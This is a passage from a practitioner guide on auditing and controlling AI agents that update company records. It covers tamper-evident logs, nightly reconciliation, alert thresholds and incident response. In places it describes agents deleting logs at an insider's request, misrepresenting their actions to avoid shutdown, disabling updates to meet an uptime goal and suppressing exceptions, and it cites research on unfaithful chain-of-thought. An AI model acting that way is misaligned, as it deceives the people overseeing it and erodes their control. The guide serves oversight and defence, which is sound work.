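Separate logs are least useful when one agent hands work to another. Suppose Palmer's letter also gives 30 April as her last day as an employee, and the reading agent returns that date by mistake. Its log shows that it opened a letter and returned a date. The records agent's log shows that it received 30 April from another internal account and proposed that date. Both logs are accurate, but without a shared identifier nobody can tell which of that morning's handovers belong together or where the error began.

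The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe the same problem in a scenario where several agents jointly approve payments or update records. They recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents. Surapani and colleagues add that intermediate agents may drop or summarise the user's original task, so that an action can be traced to a valid account but not to the person who asked for it. To keep the person traceable, Bindschaedler and colleagues have the second agent's log entry include the first agent's identity, the authority that agent passed on and the fingerprint of that agent's log entry.

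### Exposing alterations

A log is poor evidence if someone could have rewritten it after the dispute began. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a malicious insider who asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that software hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In the Palmer group, the programs around the agents write the log entries, and the agents' accounts have no access to the log.

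The company should keep the log in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones before a set date. To correct a mistake, the company adds another entry.

Hashing makes alterations visible even if someone gets around the storage controls. A hash is the kind of fingerprint that the approval gate uses. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

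fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, content of entry *n*)

Here are three consecutive entries, with the fingerprints shortened to four invented characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4207 | Deputy secretary approves 31 March | 5e0c | 7b92 |
| 4208 | Program enters 31 March | 7b92 | d630 |
| 4209 | Program sends the notice | d630 | a41f |

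Suppose someone later edits entry 4207 to name the company secretary as the approver. Anyone who recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets c318, which does not match the stored 7b92. If the forger replaces 7b92 with c318, entry 4208 still contains 7b92. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate the fingerprints of entries 4208 and 4209 as well.

A forger with full control of the log can rewrite the chain so that it remains consistent. The forger can also delete entry 4209 without breaking the chain, because no later entry refers to it. The group can catch both by giving the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control. If it sends a41f to its external auditors on the evening of 1 April and someone later rewrites these three entries, the final fingerprint will not match the auditors' copy. Entries made since the last fingerprint was sent remain exposed, so sending one daily is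 better than monthly.

A secret key makes forgery harder, because nobody can calculate a valid fingerprint without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a log against five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions and reordering, with 100 attempts at each. The software detected all 500, but the test assumed the attacker did not have the key. An administrator who controls both the log and the key could still rewrite the log.

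The method is old and well understood. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and a public, internet-wide system for checking website certificates uses a related design. Suppliers may offer to put the fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues built such a system at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they conclude that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audit. A public ledger is useful when the parties have not agreed on someone neutral to hold the fingerprints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) names trusted time-stamping services as another option, and warns that if a company runs an append-only log alone, others still have to trust that company.

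### What hashing cannot show

A hash chain shows whether an entry has changed since the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was true or whether the software recorded every event.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and made the software around the model write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

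Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects a reply in which the model asks for several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from this or one similar cause in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record of the messages between the software and the model. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared, 33 would have misled a reader, and nothing inside a record showed whether it was one of them.

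Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change to a copy of each of 115 records. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the changed copies as altered, along with 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 85% of the changed copies, but also 42% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. In one set of runs, using rules the researchers had fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a test environment, but the method suits company records because several systems already keep their own histories. The entity management system can record every change to a director's date, whichever program makes it, and Companies House publishes a filing history that the group cannot edit.

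The group should check the log for entries with no matching database change, since these may describe things that never happened. It should also check the database for changes with no log entry. The agent may have made these by an unrecorded route, or a person may have made them if people share the agent's account.

A second record proves little if the same administrator can edit both. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues reviewed, only the software running the agent wrote the agent's record. A company that relies on a supplier's built-in log may therefore have nothing to compare it with.

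### Turning a claim into something a log can settle

Suppose the company secretary tells the auditors that a person approved every change the agent made. To test this, they first have to agree on what it means. Zhao argues that a claim can be audited only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The Palmer group might restate its claim like this:

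"Between 1 and 30 April 2027, every change to a director's dates made through the records agent had prior approval for that company, person and date under version 22 of the permission rules."

To check the claim that every change was approved, the auditors would compare the approval software's log with the database's own history. One change without an approval disproves the claim, as long as the approval log is complete for that period. To support the claim, the auditors need evidence that they have seen every change, and a matching approval for each. If the approval log for one afternoon is missing, they should report the changes made then as "cannot be decided" rather than unapproved, and name the missing record.

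Zhao illustrates these outcomes with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one email shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the separate system that issues approvals has none on record. The firm's policy requires an approval from that system, so the email breaks the policy. Company records should likewise take the deputy secretary's decision from the approval software, since an agent's note that "the user confirmed" is only the agent's account.

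A digital signature on an approval can prove that someone used the deputy secretary's key, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it cannot prove she understood or intended the approval's effect. The fingerprint in entry 4208 shows what was on her screen, but whether she read it has to be judged from the seeded errors and response times.

Zhao's method has not been tested on a real company, and its proofs assume that the independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them. That assumption needs checking too, because a database set to log only changes made through its screens would miss changes made by another program.

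### The log, the minutes and the register

The signed minutes are evidence of what the directors decided. The register of members and the public record at Companies House contain facts about the company that others rely on. The audit log is evidence of how and when a record changed, so an entry in it cannot appoint a director or correct a decision.

Minutes and an audit log can disagree and both be accurate. If a subsidiary's minutes appoint David Evans from 1 April and the log shows that the agent entered 12 March, the minutes settle his start date and the log records the agent's mistake. Changing the log to match the minutes would destroy the evidence of that mistake.

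The group needs all of these records for the haulage firm's contract. Palmer's letter shows when she left, and the log shows when the group sent the notice. The Companies House record shows when the public could see the notice, which matters most to an outsider who relied on her signature.

### What an agent's reasoning is worth

Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, for example "The letter gives 31 March as her last day, so I will use that date." This reasoning is also text generated by the model and may leave out what determined the result, so it can't be assumed to explain the action.

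Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old and the questions were not office tasks, so these figures are not estimates for current agents. They do show that reasoning can look complete while omitting something that influenced the answer.

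People and AI systems also tend to overrate such text. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine records of agents' work and identify which evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share of evidence that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points. In the runs with an invented sentence, a model asked only what had happened quoted the sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

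An auditor should therefore use the agent's written reasoning as a lead, never as proof of why the agent acted. If the reasoning mentions a draft resolution, she can check whether the agent opened that draft. She can also rerun the task in a test system with the draft removed and see whether the date changes. Because an agent may act differently on identical input, she needs several runs with the draft and several without. She should give much more weight to the letter's version number, the approval software's entries and the database's history, because the model did not write them.

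Opinions differ on whether to keep an agent's reasoning at all. The Five Eyes agencies want companies to monitor it and flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their log because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to record it. A reasonable compromise is to store it separately for a short time and let only a few people read it.

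### Retention, privacy and disclosure

No single UK rule sets how long a company must keep an agent's log. The Companies Act requires companies to keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years, and most contract claims in England must start within six years. It would therefore be sensible to keep the main fields of each director change for ten years, though the company might need to keep full copies of what the model read for only a few months. It has to keep documents for as long as the entries that cite them, because a fingerprint of Palmer's letter is useless without the letter.

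But data protection law bars a company from keeping personal data for longer than it needs it. The simplest protection is to log a person's permanent number and leave out home addresses and identity codes. Where an entry must contain personal data, the software can encrypt the data and put only a fingerprint of it in the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a system in which a later deletion makes the data unrecoverable, but the fingerprints still match and the system records the deletion as a new entry.

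A fingerprint does not always hide the data behind it. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, for example, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints almost instantly. The software should therefore mix a secret random value into each fingerprint of personal data, and delete that value along with the data.

Palmer can ask for a copy of her personal data, and some of it will be in the log. The log will also contain data about the deputy secretary, including how long she took to make each decision. The group should tell staff what the log records and why, and limit who can see it.

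The log should not contain legal advice. If an agent has to open counsel's advice, the entry can give the document's number, version and fingerprint, with a link that works only for people allowed to read it. A summary would put another copy of privileged material where technicians and auditors can see it. The log itself is unlikely to be privileged, because litigation privilege in England protects documents made mainly for litigation, and the software writes log entries routinely.

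A company in litigation may therefore have to disclose relevant parts of the log, even embarrassing ones. English rules treat electronic records as documents. In the business courts, a company that knows it may become a party to a case must preserve relevant documents and suspend routine deletion. US federal courts can penalise a company that loses electronic records it cannot replace because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. The group needs a way to stop automatic deletion for PAL-13 without keeping everything else for ever.

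The company also needs to be able to disclose one change without exposing the other 23. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only the keys to those three. The other events stay protected only while the company controls disclosure, because a court could order it to hand over the higher-level key that opens a whole batch.

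### Keeping the log small enough to search

If each of the 600 monthly proposals in the earlier example produces six entries, the log grows by 3,600 entries a month. At two kilobytes per entry, they take up about 7 megabytes, less than a few photographs.

Full copies of the model's input take far more space, because the program resends the whole text at every step. If each proposal needs ten steps of 200 kilobytes, the same month's work produces 1.2 gigabytes, most of it repeated letters and records. Storing each document once and logging its fingerprint avoids the repetition.

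Storage is cheap, so the bigger problem is finding the right record. In tests on invented data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for actions that a safety rule had checked. Every result was relevant when they searched separate fields, but only about one in 77 was relevant with a plain text search. If a supplier promises to "log everything", the company should ask it to find the approval for one named change.

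### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to high-risk systems.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | In practice the provider, who must design the system to comply | The system can automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
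| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the company using the system | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, and for at least six months |

Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. The duties take effect with the Act's other high-risk rules, from December 2027 at the earliest. They could cover an agent that ranks candidates for the board, but not one that only updates directors' dates.

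Article 26 covers only logs under the company's control. When a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier may hold all the logs, so the company could comply and still have nothing to show the haulage firm's lawyers. Keeping logs for six months would also not be enough, since the lawyers asked nine months after the change. The contract with the supplier therefore has to give the company its own copy.

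The Act does not prescribe a hash chain or a list of fields for this kind of work, and Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Detailed standards were still unfinished in late September 2026, with an international standard on AI logging at the final-draft stage and a European one awaiting approval.

### The reconstruction test

The best way to test a log is to use it before a dispute arises. Every quarter, the Palmer group can pick one past change and ask someone who did not work on it to rebuild its history within two hours, using only the log and the documents it cites.

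The group should choose the change from the entity management system or the Companies House filing history. If it chose from the log, it could never pick a change that the log had missed. The test might run like this:

1. The internal auditor picks David Evans's appointment to the joint venture and starts the clock.
2. The tester finds the identifier and lists every event in order, from the request to the registry's acceptance.
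3. She opens the exact version of each document the agent read and checks its fingerprint.
4. She identifies who approved the change, what they saw and which version of the rules applied.
5. She compares the old and new values with the database's own history, and the chain's latest fingerprint with the copy held by the external auditors.
6. She writes a one-page account, marking anything she cannot establish, and the auditor compares it with the signed shareholders' resolution.

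A tester may find that a link leads to a deleted draft, that an agent release listed in the log is undocumented, or that only one engineer can read the entries. The log has failed if she has to call the deputy secretary to learn who approved the appointment, even if the answer she gets is correct.

Some tests should use a copy of the log with a missing entry or a changed approver. Zhao proposes a similar exercise, scored partly on whether testers correctly say they cannot decide. If the auditor removes an approval and someone still explains the change without mentioning the gap, that person has guessed and may do the same in a real investigation.

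## Reporting exceptions

The audit log lets the Palmer group reconstruct a change after someone questions it. But most wrong changes look like correct ones, so the group also needs a way to find the changes worth questioning. An exception is an event outside set limits that a person must look at, such as a refused action or a mismatch between records.

### What counts as an exception

The group should list its exceptions before the agent starts work, because staff can't apply a rule like "report anything unusual" consistently.

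| Exception | Example | What reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused action | The agent proposes a date at a thirteenth company | Permission check |
| Missing or conflicting source | Palmer's letter gives two leaving dates | The agent |
| Repeated attempts | The agent submits the same proposal four times in ten minutes | Permission check |
| Unusual volume | One set of minutes produces 40 tasks | A program that counts actions |
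| Overdue approval | A proposal is still waiting at 17:00 on 2 April | Approval software |
| Human correction | The deputy secretary changes the agent's date | Approval software |
| Mismatch between records | The entity management system and Companies House list different directors | Nightly comparison |

Human corrections are the exceptions most likely to go unreported. An approver who spots a wrong date may fix it directly in the entity management system, and nobody else learns that the agent misread the letter. The approval software should record each correction with a reason from a short list, such as "wrong person" or "unsigned draft".

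COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) says that a pattern of exceptions can point to a fault in the model or the system around it, though a single correction reveals little. COSO is a private-sector committee, sponsored by five accounting and audit associations, that publishes a framework for internal controls, the checks a company runs on its own work.

### Why the agent's own reports are not enough

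An agent can report some problems that ordinary software would miss, such as a letter with two possible leaving dates. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes an invented audit firm whose AI tool reviews contracts and requests an auditor's help when its confidence is low. Before releasing the tool, the firm tests it on deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it requests help.

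Relying on an agent to ask about doubtful cases works only when it identifies them as doubtful. For example, an agent that picks the wrong David Evans without identifying the choice as doubtful will not ask.

An agent may also conceal a problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or hide weaknesses it has found, though they don't estimate how often this happens. They also describe a simpler risk, that an agent told to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to keep the number of exceptions low could likewise stop raising them, so the group should never give it that goal.

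Omissions are harder still for an agent to report. In one of COSO's example cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the AI failed to record the monthly cost. The team found the gap only when it compared the month's figures with what it expected. Similarly, if the Palmer group's agent never opens the resolution for company 11, there is no action to refuse or proposal to approve, so somebody has to compare the records with the decisions to find the omission.

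### Comparing four records each night

Reconciliation means comparing records that should agree and explaining every difference. The Palmer group compares the decisions recorded in its signed papers, the action log, the entity management system and the public register. An ordinary program can make this comparison because it only has to match numbers and dates.

The person who took the minutes first turns the decisions into a list, typing in each company's number, the director's permanent number, the type of change and the date, and the chair confirms it. Palmer's departures come from her letter. The agent must have no part in making the list, because otherwise the program would be comparing the agent's reading with itself.

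Each night the program then works through six steps:

1. It collects all four records and confirms that each copy is complete and up to date.
2. It matches entries by company number, person's number and type of change.
3. It compares the dates, the filing status and whether someone has closed the task.
4. It searches in the other direction, for changes in the entity management system or at Companies House that have no decision behind them.
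5. It sorts the differences into unauthorised changes, timing differences and data differences.
6. It gives each difference an owner and a deadline, and keeps it open until a later comparison shows that the records agree.

The first step prevents false reassurance. In another of COSO's examples, a data source stopped updating, and an AI system kept producing market summaries that left out a competitor's new product. Similarly, if the program's copy of the public register is a week old, the comparison may show no discrepancies while missing a week of changes. A missing or outdated copy should therefore count as an exception too.

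When it sorts the differences, the program should check for authority first. A change with no recorded decision or approval is unauthorised until somebody produces the record. If there is a decision and one record has yet to be updated but is still within the time allowed, the difference is one of timing. Anything else is a data difference, such as a wrong date. If the program checked timing first, it could mistake a director's unauthorised appointment for one that had not yet reached Companies House.

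### The wrong date at company 9

Suppose the early draft that gave Evans's start date as 15 April instead of 1 April was company 9's, and the assistant secretary uploads it under the signed version's file name.

The reading agent returns 15 April, which passes the permission check. The deputy secretary sees that the date matches the passage shown beside it and approves it. Typing in the date herself first wouldn't have helped, because she would have read the same draft. The audit log records all of this accurately, and its fingerprints match.

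The filing program holds each notice until the change takes effect, so it schedules this one for 15 April. Comparing only the entity management system with Companies House would not reveal the mistake, because neither shows Evans as a current director of company 9 until 15 April, and both would show the same wrong date afterwards.

The full comparison on the night of 1 April includes the list of decisions, and produces these results:

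| Result | Type of difference | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 24 changes agree in all four records | None | None | None |
| Three changes are waiting for Companies House to accept the notice | Timing | Assistant secretary | 5 April |
| Company 9: Evans starts on 1 April in the list of decisions but 15 April in the entity management system | Data | Company secretary | Noon on 2 April |
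| Company 4: a director outside the Palmer changes has an end date with no decision or approval behind it | Unauthorised change | Head of corporate systems | 09:30 on 2 April |

The company secretary opens the signed resolution for company 9, replaces the draft in the folder and proposes the correct date. The deputy secretary approves the date, and the group can file an accurate notice before the 15 April deadline. The company secretary also checks the other 11 folders for drafts with the wrong file name. The unexplained end date at company 4 has the shortest deadline because it may be an incident.

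A person still has to type in 24 dates, but this takes a few minutes, and the agents and programs prepare the tasks, updates and notices. The list is useful because the person made it without seeing the agent's work. However, if the minute-taker types the wrong date and the chair confirms it, the comparison will report the correct record as an error. If both the list and the agent use the permanent number of the wrong Evans, the comparison will not detect the mistake.

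### Setting the thresholds

A mismatch between two dates can be identified without setting a limit. For exceptions such as unusual volume, someone has to choose a limit, which affects both how many errors the group finds and how many false alarms it has to examine.

Suppose the group's agents and programs take 2,000 actions a month, of which 10 are wrong. A check scores each action for how unusual it looks and flags those above a limit. It catches 8 of the 10 errors, but also flags 5% of the 1,990 correct actions:

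Correct actions flagged: 0.05 × 1,990 ≈ 100

Total alerts: 8 + 100 ≈ 108

Share of alerts that are real: 8 ÷ 108 ≈ 7%

About 13 of every 14 alerts are false, even though the check catches most errors and wrongly flags only 5% of correct actions. Correct actions are so much more common than errors that 5% of them outnumber the errors. At ten minutes per alert, staff spend about 18 hours a month reviewing alerts.

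The group could change the limit. These invented figures show what it might gain and lose:

| Setting | Errors caught | Correct actions flagged | Alerts a month | Share that are real | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 6 of 10 | 1% | 26 | 23% | 4 |
| Current limit | 8 of 10 | 5% | 108 | 7% | 18 |
| Loose limit | 9 of 10 | 10% | 208 | 4% | 35 |

Moving from the current limit to the strict one saves about 14 hours a month but leaves two more errors undetected, so the group has to decide whether finding each extra error is worth about seven hours of work. It probably is if the error could be a wrong bank signatory, but perhaps not if it is a misspelt street name. The group can therefore set different limits for different records.

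Other checks also affect the choice. The invented firm in the FRC's guidance gives each contract a risk score, and auditors test those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the risky contracts but gives auditors more to test. The firm considers its other audit procedures when setting the threshold. Likewise, the Palmer group can accept a stricter limit on unusual dates if the nightly comparison already catches most wrong dates.

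As the agent improves, a larger share of the alerts are false. If it makes only five errors a month and the check catches four, the check still produces about 104 alerts, of which only 4% are real. Staff may then stop taking the alerts seriously.

The group can remove the cause of some false alarms without missing any errors. In one of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting caused an AI system to flag many matching transactions as exceptions, which delayed the month-end accounts by two days. The team fixed the problem by checking the exchange rates automatically each morning. The Palmer group might find that many of its timing alerts come from a program that counts bank holidays as working days.

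Silencing alerts is quicker but riskier. If someone turns off the alerts for late acceptances when Companies House is slow one week, and nobody turns them back on, the group may not realise in June that a notice never arrived. COSO recommends that rules for silencing alerts expire automatically and that two people approve any change to how the checks detect problems.

The response should also depend on the type of alert. IMDA suggests reviewing lower-priority alerts at a scheduled time and pausing the agent for higher-priority ones until a person has looked at them. If the group paused its agent for all 108 alerts a month, it would do so about five times every working day, and most of those pauses would be unnecessary. It should save automatic pauses for clear breaches, such as an attempt to change the register of members.

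### Who receives the reports

| Recipient | How often | What they receive | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: assistant secretary | Daily | Every open exception, with the conflicting records side by side | Whether to correct, chase or escalate it |
| Risk owner: company secretary | Weekly | Overdue exceptions, repeated causes, silenced alerts and changes to limits | Whether to change the agent's instructions, its limits or staffing |
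| Audit committee, for the board | Quarterly | A half-page report | Whether the agent keeps its current permissions |

The company secretary is accountable for the agent and usually prepares the board's papers, so she would be reporting on her own work. Internal audit should sometimes recalculate her figures from the original records. COSO says oversight bodies should be able to challenge what they are told and ask for independent validation.

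Some exceptions are too urgent for the quarterly report. Telukunta and colleagues draw on the management theorist Stafford Beer's "algedonic channel", which sends a severe warning straight to the person accountable, bypassing managers who might soften it. In the Palmer group, an unauthorised change to the register of members could be reported to the chair of the audit committee the same day.

Telukunta and colleagues also propose linking an agent's freedom to an "error budget", an idea borrowed from engineers who run large websites. The board might allow three wrong changes a quarter to reach Companies House or a bank. After the second, the agent could handle only wholly owned companies, and after the third, staff would take back the work. This gives the board a clear rule for when to intervene, but staff who want to keep the agent may look less hard for errors. The budget is therefore safe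 only if someone other than those staff measures how well the checks catch errors.

### Half a page for the board

A board doesn't need the number of alerts or the agent's average confidence score. The audit committee's report for April to June 2027 might look like this:

**AI agents in company records**

| Measure | Result | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes found after they took effect | 23 of 6,000 actions | 30 |
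| Wrong changes that reached Companies House or a bank | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong changes first noticed by an outsider | 1 | 0 |
| Planted errors that the checks caught | 24 of 30 | At least 27 |
| Exceptions past their deadline | 3, the oldest by 12 days | 0 |
| Nights without a complete comparison | 2 of 91 | 0 |

*Both errors that reached Companies House came from unsigned drafts, and we have corrected them. A bank noticed one of them before we did. The checks missed six planted errors, four of them in joint ventures. We ask the committee to stop the agent's work on joint ventures until the checks pass a new test.*

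The planted errors work like the seeded errors that test the approvers, except that internal audit puts them into a copy of the data. They help the committee interpret the other figures, because a low exception count can mean either that the agent makes few mistakes or that the checks miss them.

Suppose checks find eight wrong changes in April and only two in May. If they still catch 80% of planted errors, the agent probably made two or three mistakes in May (2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5). If they now catch only 20%, it probably made about ten (2 ÷ 0.2 = 10), as many as in April (8 ÷ 0.8 = 10). These estimates are rough for the same reasons that the approvers' catch rates are.

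Checks can weaken without anyone noticing. In another COSO example, a system that looked for duplicate suppliers stopped finding matches when staff added suppliers in a local currency format. The failure would have looked like an improvement on a monthly chart of duplicates.

The group can also estimate how many errors the automatic check missed without planting any. Suppose the check finds eight errors in a month. Someone who hasn't seen its results then re-examines a random half of the month's actions and finds five errors, four of which the check had also caught. That suggests the check catches about 80% of errors, so there were probably about ten in total. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and it will be too low if the person and the check tend to miss the same kinds of error.

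### Testing controls that involve AI

Auditors reviewing these controls have some new guidance, though little of it deals with company registers. COSO's paper, released on 23 February 2026, applies COSO's existing framework to AI and advises companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the paper as applicable to all entities.

The amount of evidence needed depends on whether management relies on the AI. COSO defines reliance for controls over financial reporting, but the idea is also useful for company records. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. A manager who approves the entries using only the AI's output is relying on it. COSO does not consider her to be relying on the AI if she repeats the matching herself, for all the entries or a sample, and records her review.

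A company that relies on AI in this way should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, record how it resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence to show that the control works. An ordinary program runs the Palmer group's nightly comparison, so signing it off does not mean relying on AI. If a supplier replaced that program with a language model and the company secretary signed off the model's summary, she would need all this evidence.

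COSO's distinction is too lenient when the sample is small. A manager who rechecks five matches out of 600 still depends on the AI for the other 595. Before accepting less evidence, an auditor should ask how many errors a sample of that size could miss.

COSO lists five ways to test or support a control that uses AI:

- People review the output, either in full or by sampling.
- The company tests the system on cases with known answers.
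- The company compares the output with that of another model or a program with fixed rules.
- Software monitors the output for anomalies.
- An outside party reviews or certifies the system.

COSO describes these checks as emerging practice and gives no figures for how many errors each one catches. For directors' dates, the strongest check is probably comparison with an independent list, because each date has a correct answer. Comparing two models' answers would not catch the error in the mislabelled draft for company 9, because both models would return 15 April.

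COSO also expects companies to move from pass or fail towards acceptable ranges on several measures. A range makes sense for spelling errors in addresses, but a single unauthorised change to the register of members should still count as a failure.

*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) announces guidance that the FRC calls the first from any audit regulator in the world. The guidance is for audit firms using their own AI tools, so it does not set rules for the Palmer group's controls, but one of its examples is relevant. An invented firm uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes, and its auditors must also read the minutes. The FRC explains that the firm would tolerate fewer flaws in the summaries if the auditors didn't read the originals. A company can apply the same reasoning by demanding a lower error rate wherever it reduces human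 review.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), one of COSO's sponsors, has its own AI Auditing Framework. According to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), the IIA recently added practical tools to help auditors apply it to governance, risks and controls. In the notice for a June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), the IIA told internal auditors that it was not too early to think about agents, even if agents were not in their audit plan for the year. In a group whose agents already prepare statutory filings, internal audit should go further and test the nightly comparison before the agents go live and again whenever somebody changes its rules.

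## Responding to an incident

The nightly comparison found an end date at company 4 that nobody had decided or approved. The group should treat this as an incident until someone explains the date, because waiting for proof gives the agent time to repeat the mistake. An incident is an event in which an agent has caused, or may have caused, an unauthorised or wrong change, a disclosure or a disruption.

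The response has nine steps:

1. Recognise the incident and grade it.
2. Stop the agent.
3. Withdraw its credentials.
4. Halt the work it has already queued.
5. Preserve the evidence.
6. Find every affected record and everyone who received it.
7. Correct the records.
8. Notify the people who need to know.
9. Decide whether and how to restart.

The first four steps should take minutes, and several people can work on them at once. Some notifications also have to come early. For example, if someone wrongly listed as a signatory could still move money, the treasurer should phone the bank before anyone starts to investigate.

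### Grading the incident

| Grade | Test | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The group knows the cause, and nobody has used the wrong information | A misspelt name in one record | The operator corrects it the same day |
| Serious | The error has reached another system or somebody outside the company | One notice with a wrong date | Pause that type of action and tell the company secretary within an hour |
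| Critical | Several companies, money or confidential information are at risk, or the agent may still be doing harm | Wrong dates at 12 companies, or leaked board papers | Pause everything that may be involved and tell the chair of the audit committee the same day |

The initial grade should reflect what may have happened, because the facts usually aren't known until later. The changed date at company 4 starts as critical, since nobody knows what made the change or whether it will happen again. If it turns out an hour later that a colleague forgot to record an approval, the company secretary can lower the grade.

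The assistant secretary, who reads the exceptions each morning, should be able to pause the agents without asking anyone. A needless pause loses an hour or two of work, which is much less harmful than a batch of false filings.

### Stopping the agent and the work it has started

Typing "stop" may not halt an agent, because its model receives the word as more text to process. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, recommend stop controls that work outside the agent and that it cannot tamper with. They also describe IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then cuts it off from sensitive systems, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases.

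For company records, pausing the agent is usually the best first step because it preserves the agent's memory and unfinished tasks for investigators. Shutting the agent down can destroy both. Tencent Cloud, for example, runs each agent session on its own virtual machine and clears the memory when the session ends. This protects confidential data, but someone has to copy the memory before ending the session.

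Whether to pause one agent or all of them depends on what they share. If the fault is in a template for minutes, every agent that reads those minutes is suspect. If someone has stolen a key, every system that accepts it is at risk. When the group can't identify the cause quickly, it should pause every agent that can propose or make changes, along with the programs that carry out their proposals. At 600 proposals a month, staff would then have to prepare about 30 each working day by hand. Simple functions such as deadline reminders can continue, because they run on fixed rules.

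Pausing an agent does not stop someone else from using a copy of its key, so the system owner also has to withdraw the key and end any open sessions. The owner should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deletion may remove its history. If an outsider may have seen the Companies House authentication codes, the group must change them, but it then can't file its own corrections online until staff have the new codes.

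None of this stops a notice that has already left the agent. An approved notice waits in a separate filing program, which will send it even if the model is switched off. Once the notice reaches the registry, the group can't recall it. According to Companies House's *Registrar of Companies*, a digital document counts as received when the registry's system gives it "queued" status, before the registry accepts it. The group therefore needs one switch for the agents and another for outgoing work.

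The delay in reaching that second switch determines how many more errors leave the company:

Further wrong notices = notices sent per hour × hours until someone halts them

If an agent sends 20 notices an hour and a person takes 45 minutes to stop it, 15 more notices go out. Halving either the sending rate or the delay halves that number, and slowing the agent may be easier than getting a person to respond twice as fast.

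### Undoing or correcting

Before anyone changes a record, someone should save the audit log, the documents the agent read, the screens the approver saw, the software versions and the contents of the queue. Routine deletion has to stop too.

The team then makes two lists, one of affected records and one of everybody who may have relied on them. It should search for every change with the same possible cause, because people may have noticed only a few of the errors. For each wrong date, the second list might include the bank, the auditors, a lender and any colleague who downloaded the signatory list.

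Reversing all the changes at once can send a second wave of automatic updates to other systems before anyone knows who received the first. But the longer a wrong date remains, the more people may use it. A sensible compromise is to mark the records as "under correction" immediately and stop other systems from copying them, then correct them once the team has saved the old values and traced the copies.

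Undoing an agent's change may restore a value that is also wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud wants agents to have "undo stacks", which group actions so that a person can reverse them together. That would help with an accidental deletion. But if an agent enters the wrong leaving date for a departed director, undoing the change makes the record show her as a current director again. The group has to enter the right date from her letter.

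Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in. That may be the company, the supplier or both, so they should agree in the contract who restores what.

### Twelve wrong dates, hour by hour

Suppose Helen Marsh, the group's operations director, resigns from 12 subsidiary boards on 3 September 2027. The boards meet on 14 September and note her resignation. Each company must notify Companies House by 17 September, 14 days after she left.

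A new template for minutes prints the meeting date beside every item, and the assistant secretary uploads the minutes without Marsh's letter. The reading agent returns the meeting date, 14 September, for all 12 companies. The task allows any date in September, so the proposals pass the permission check. The deputy secretary sees the words "14 September 2027: resignation of Helen Marsh noted" beside each proposal. She approves nine on Wednesday and three early on Thursday.

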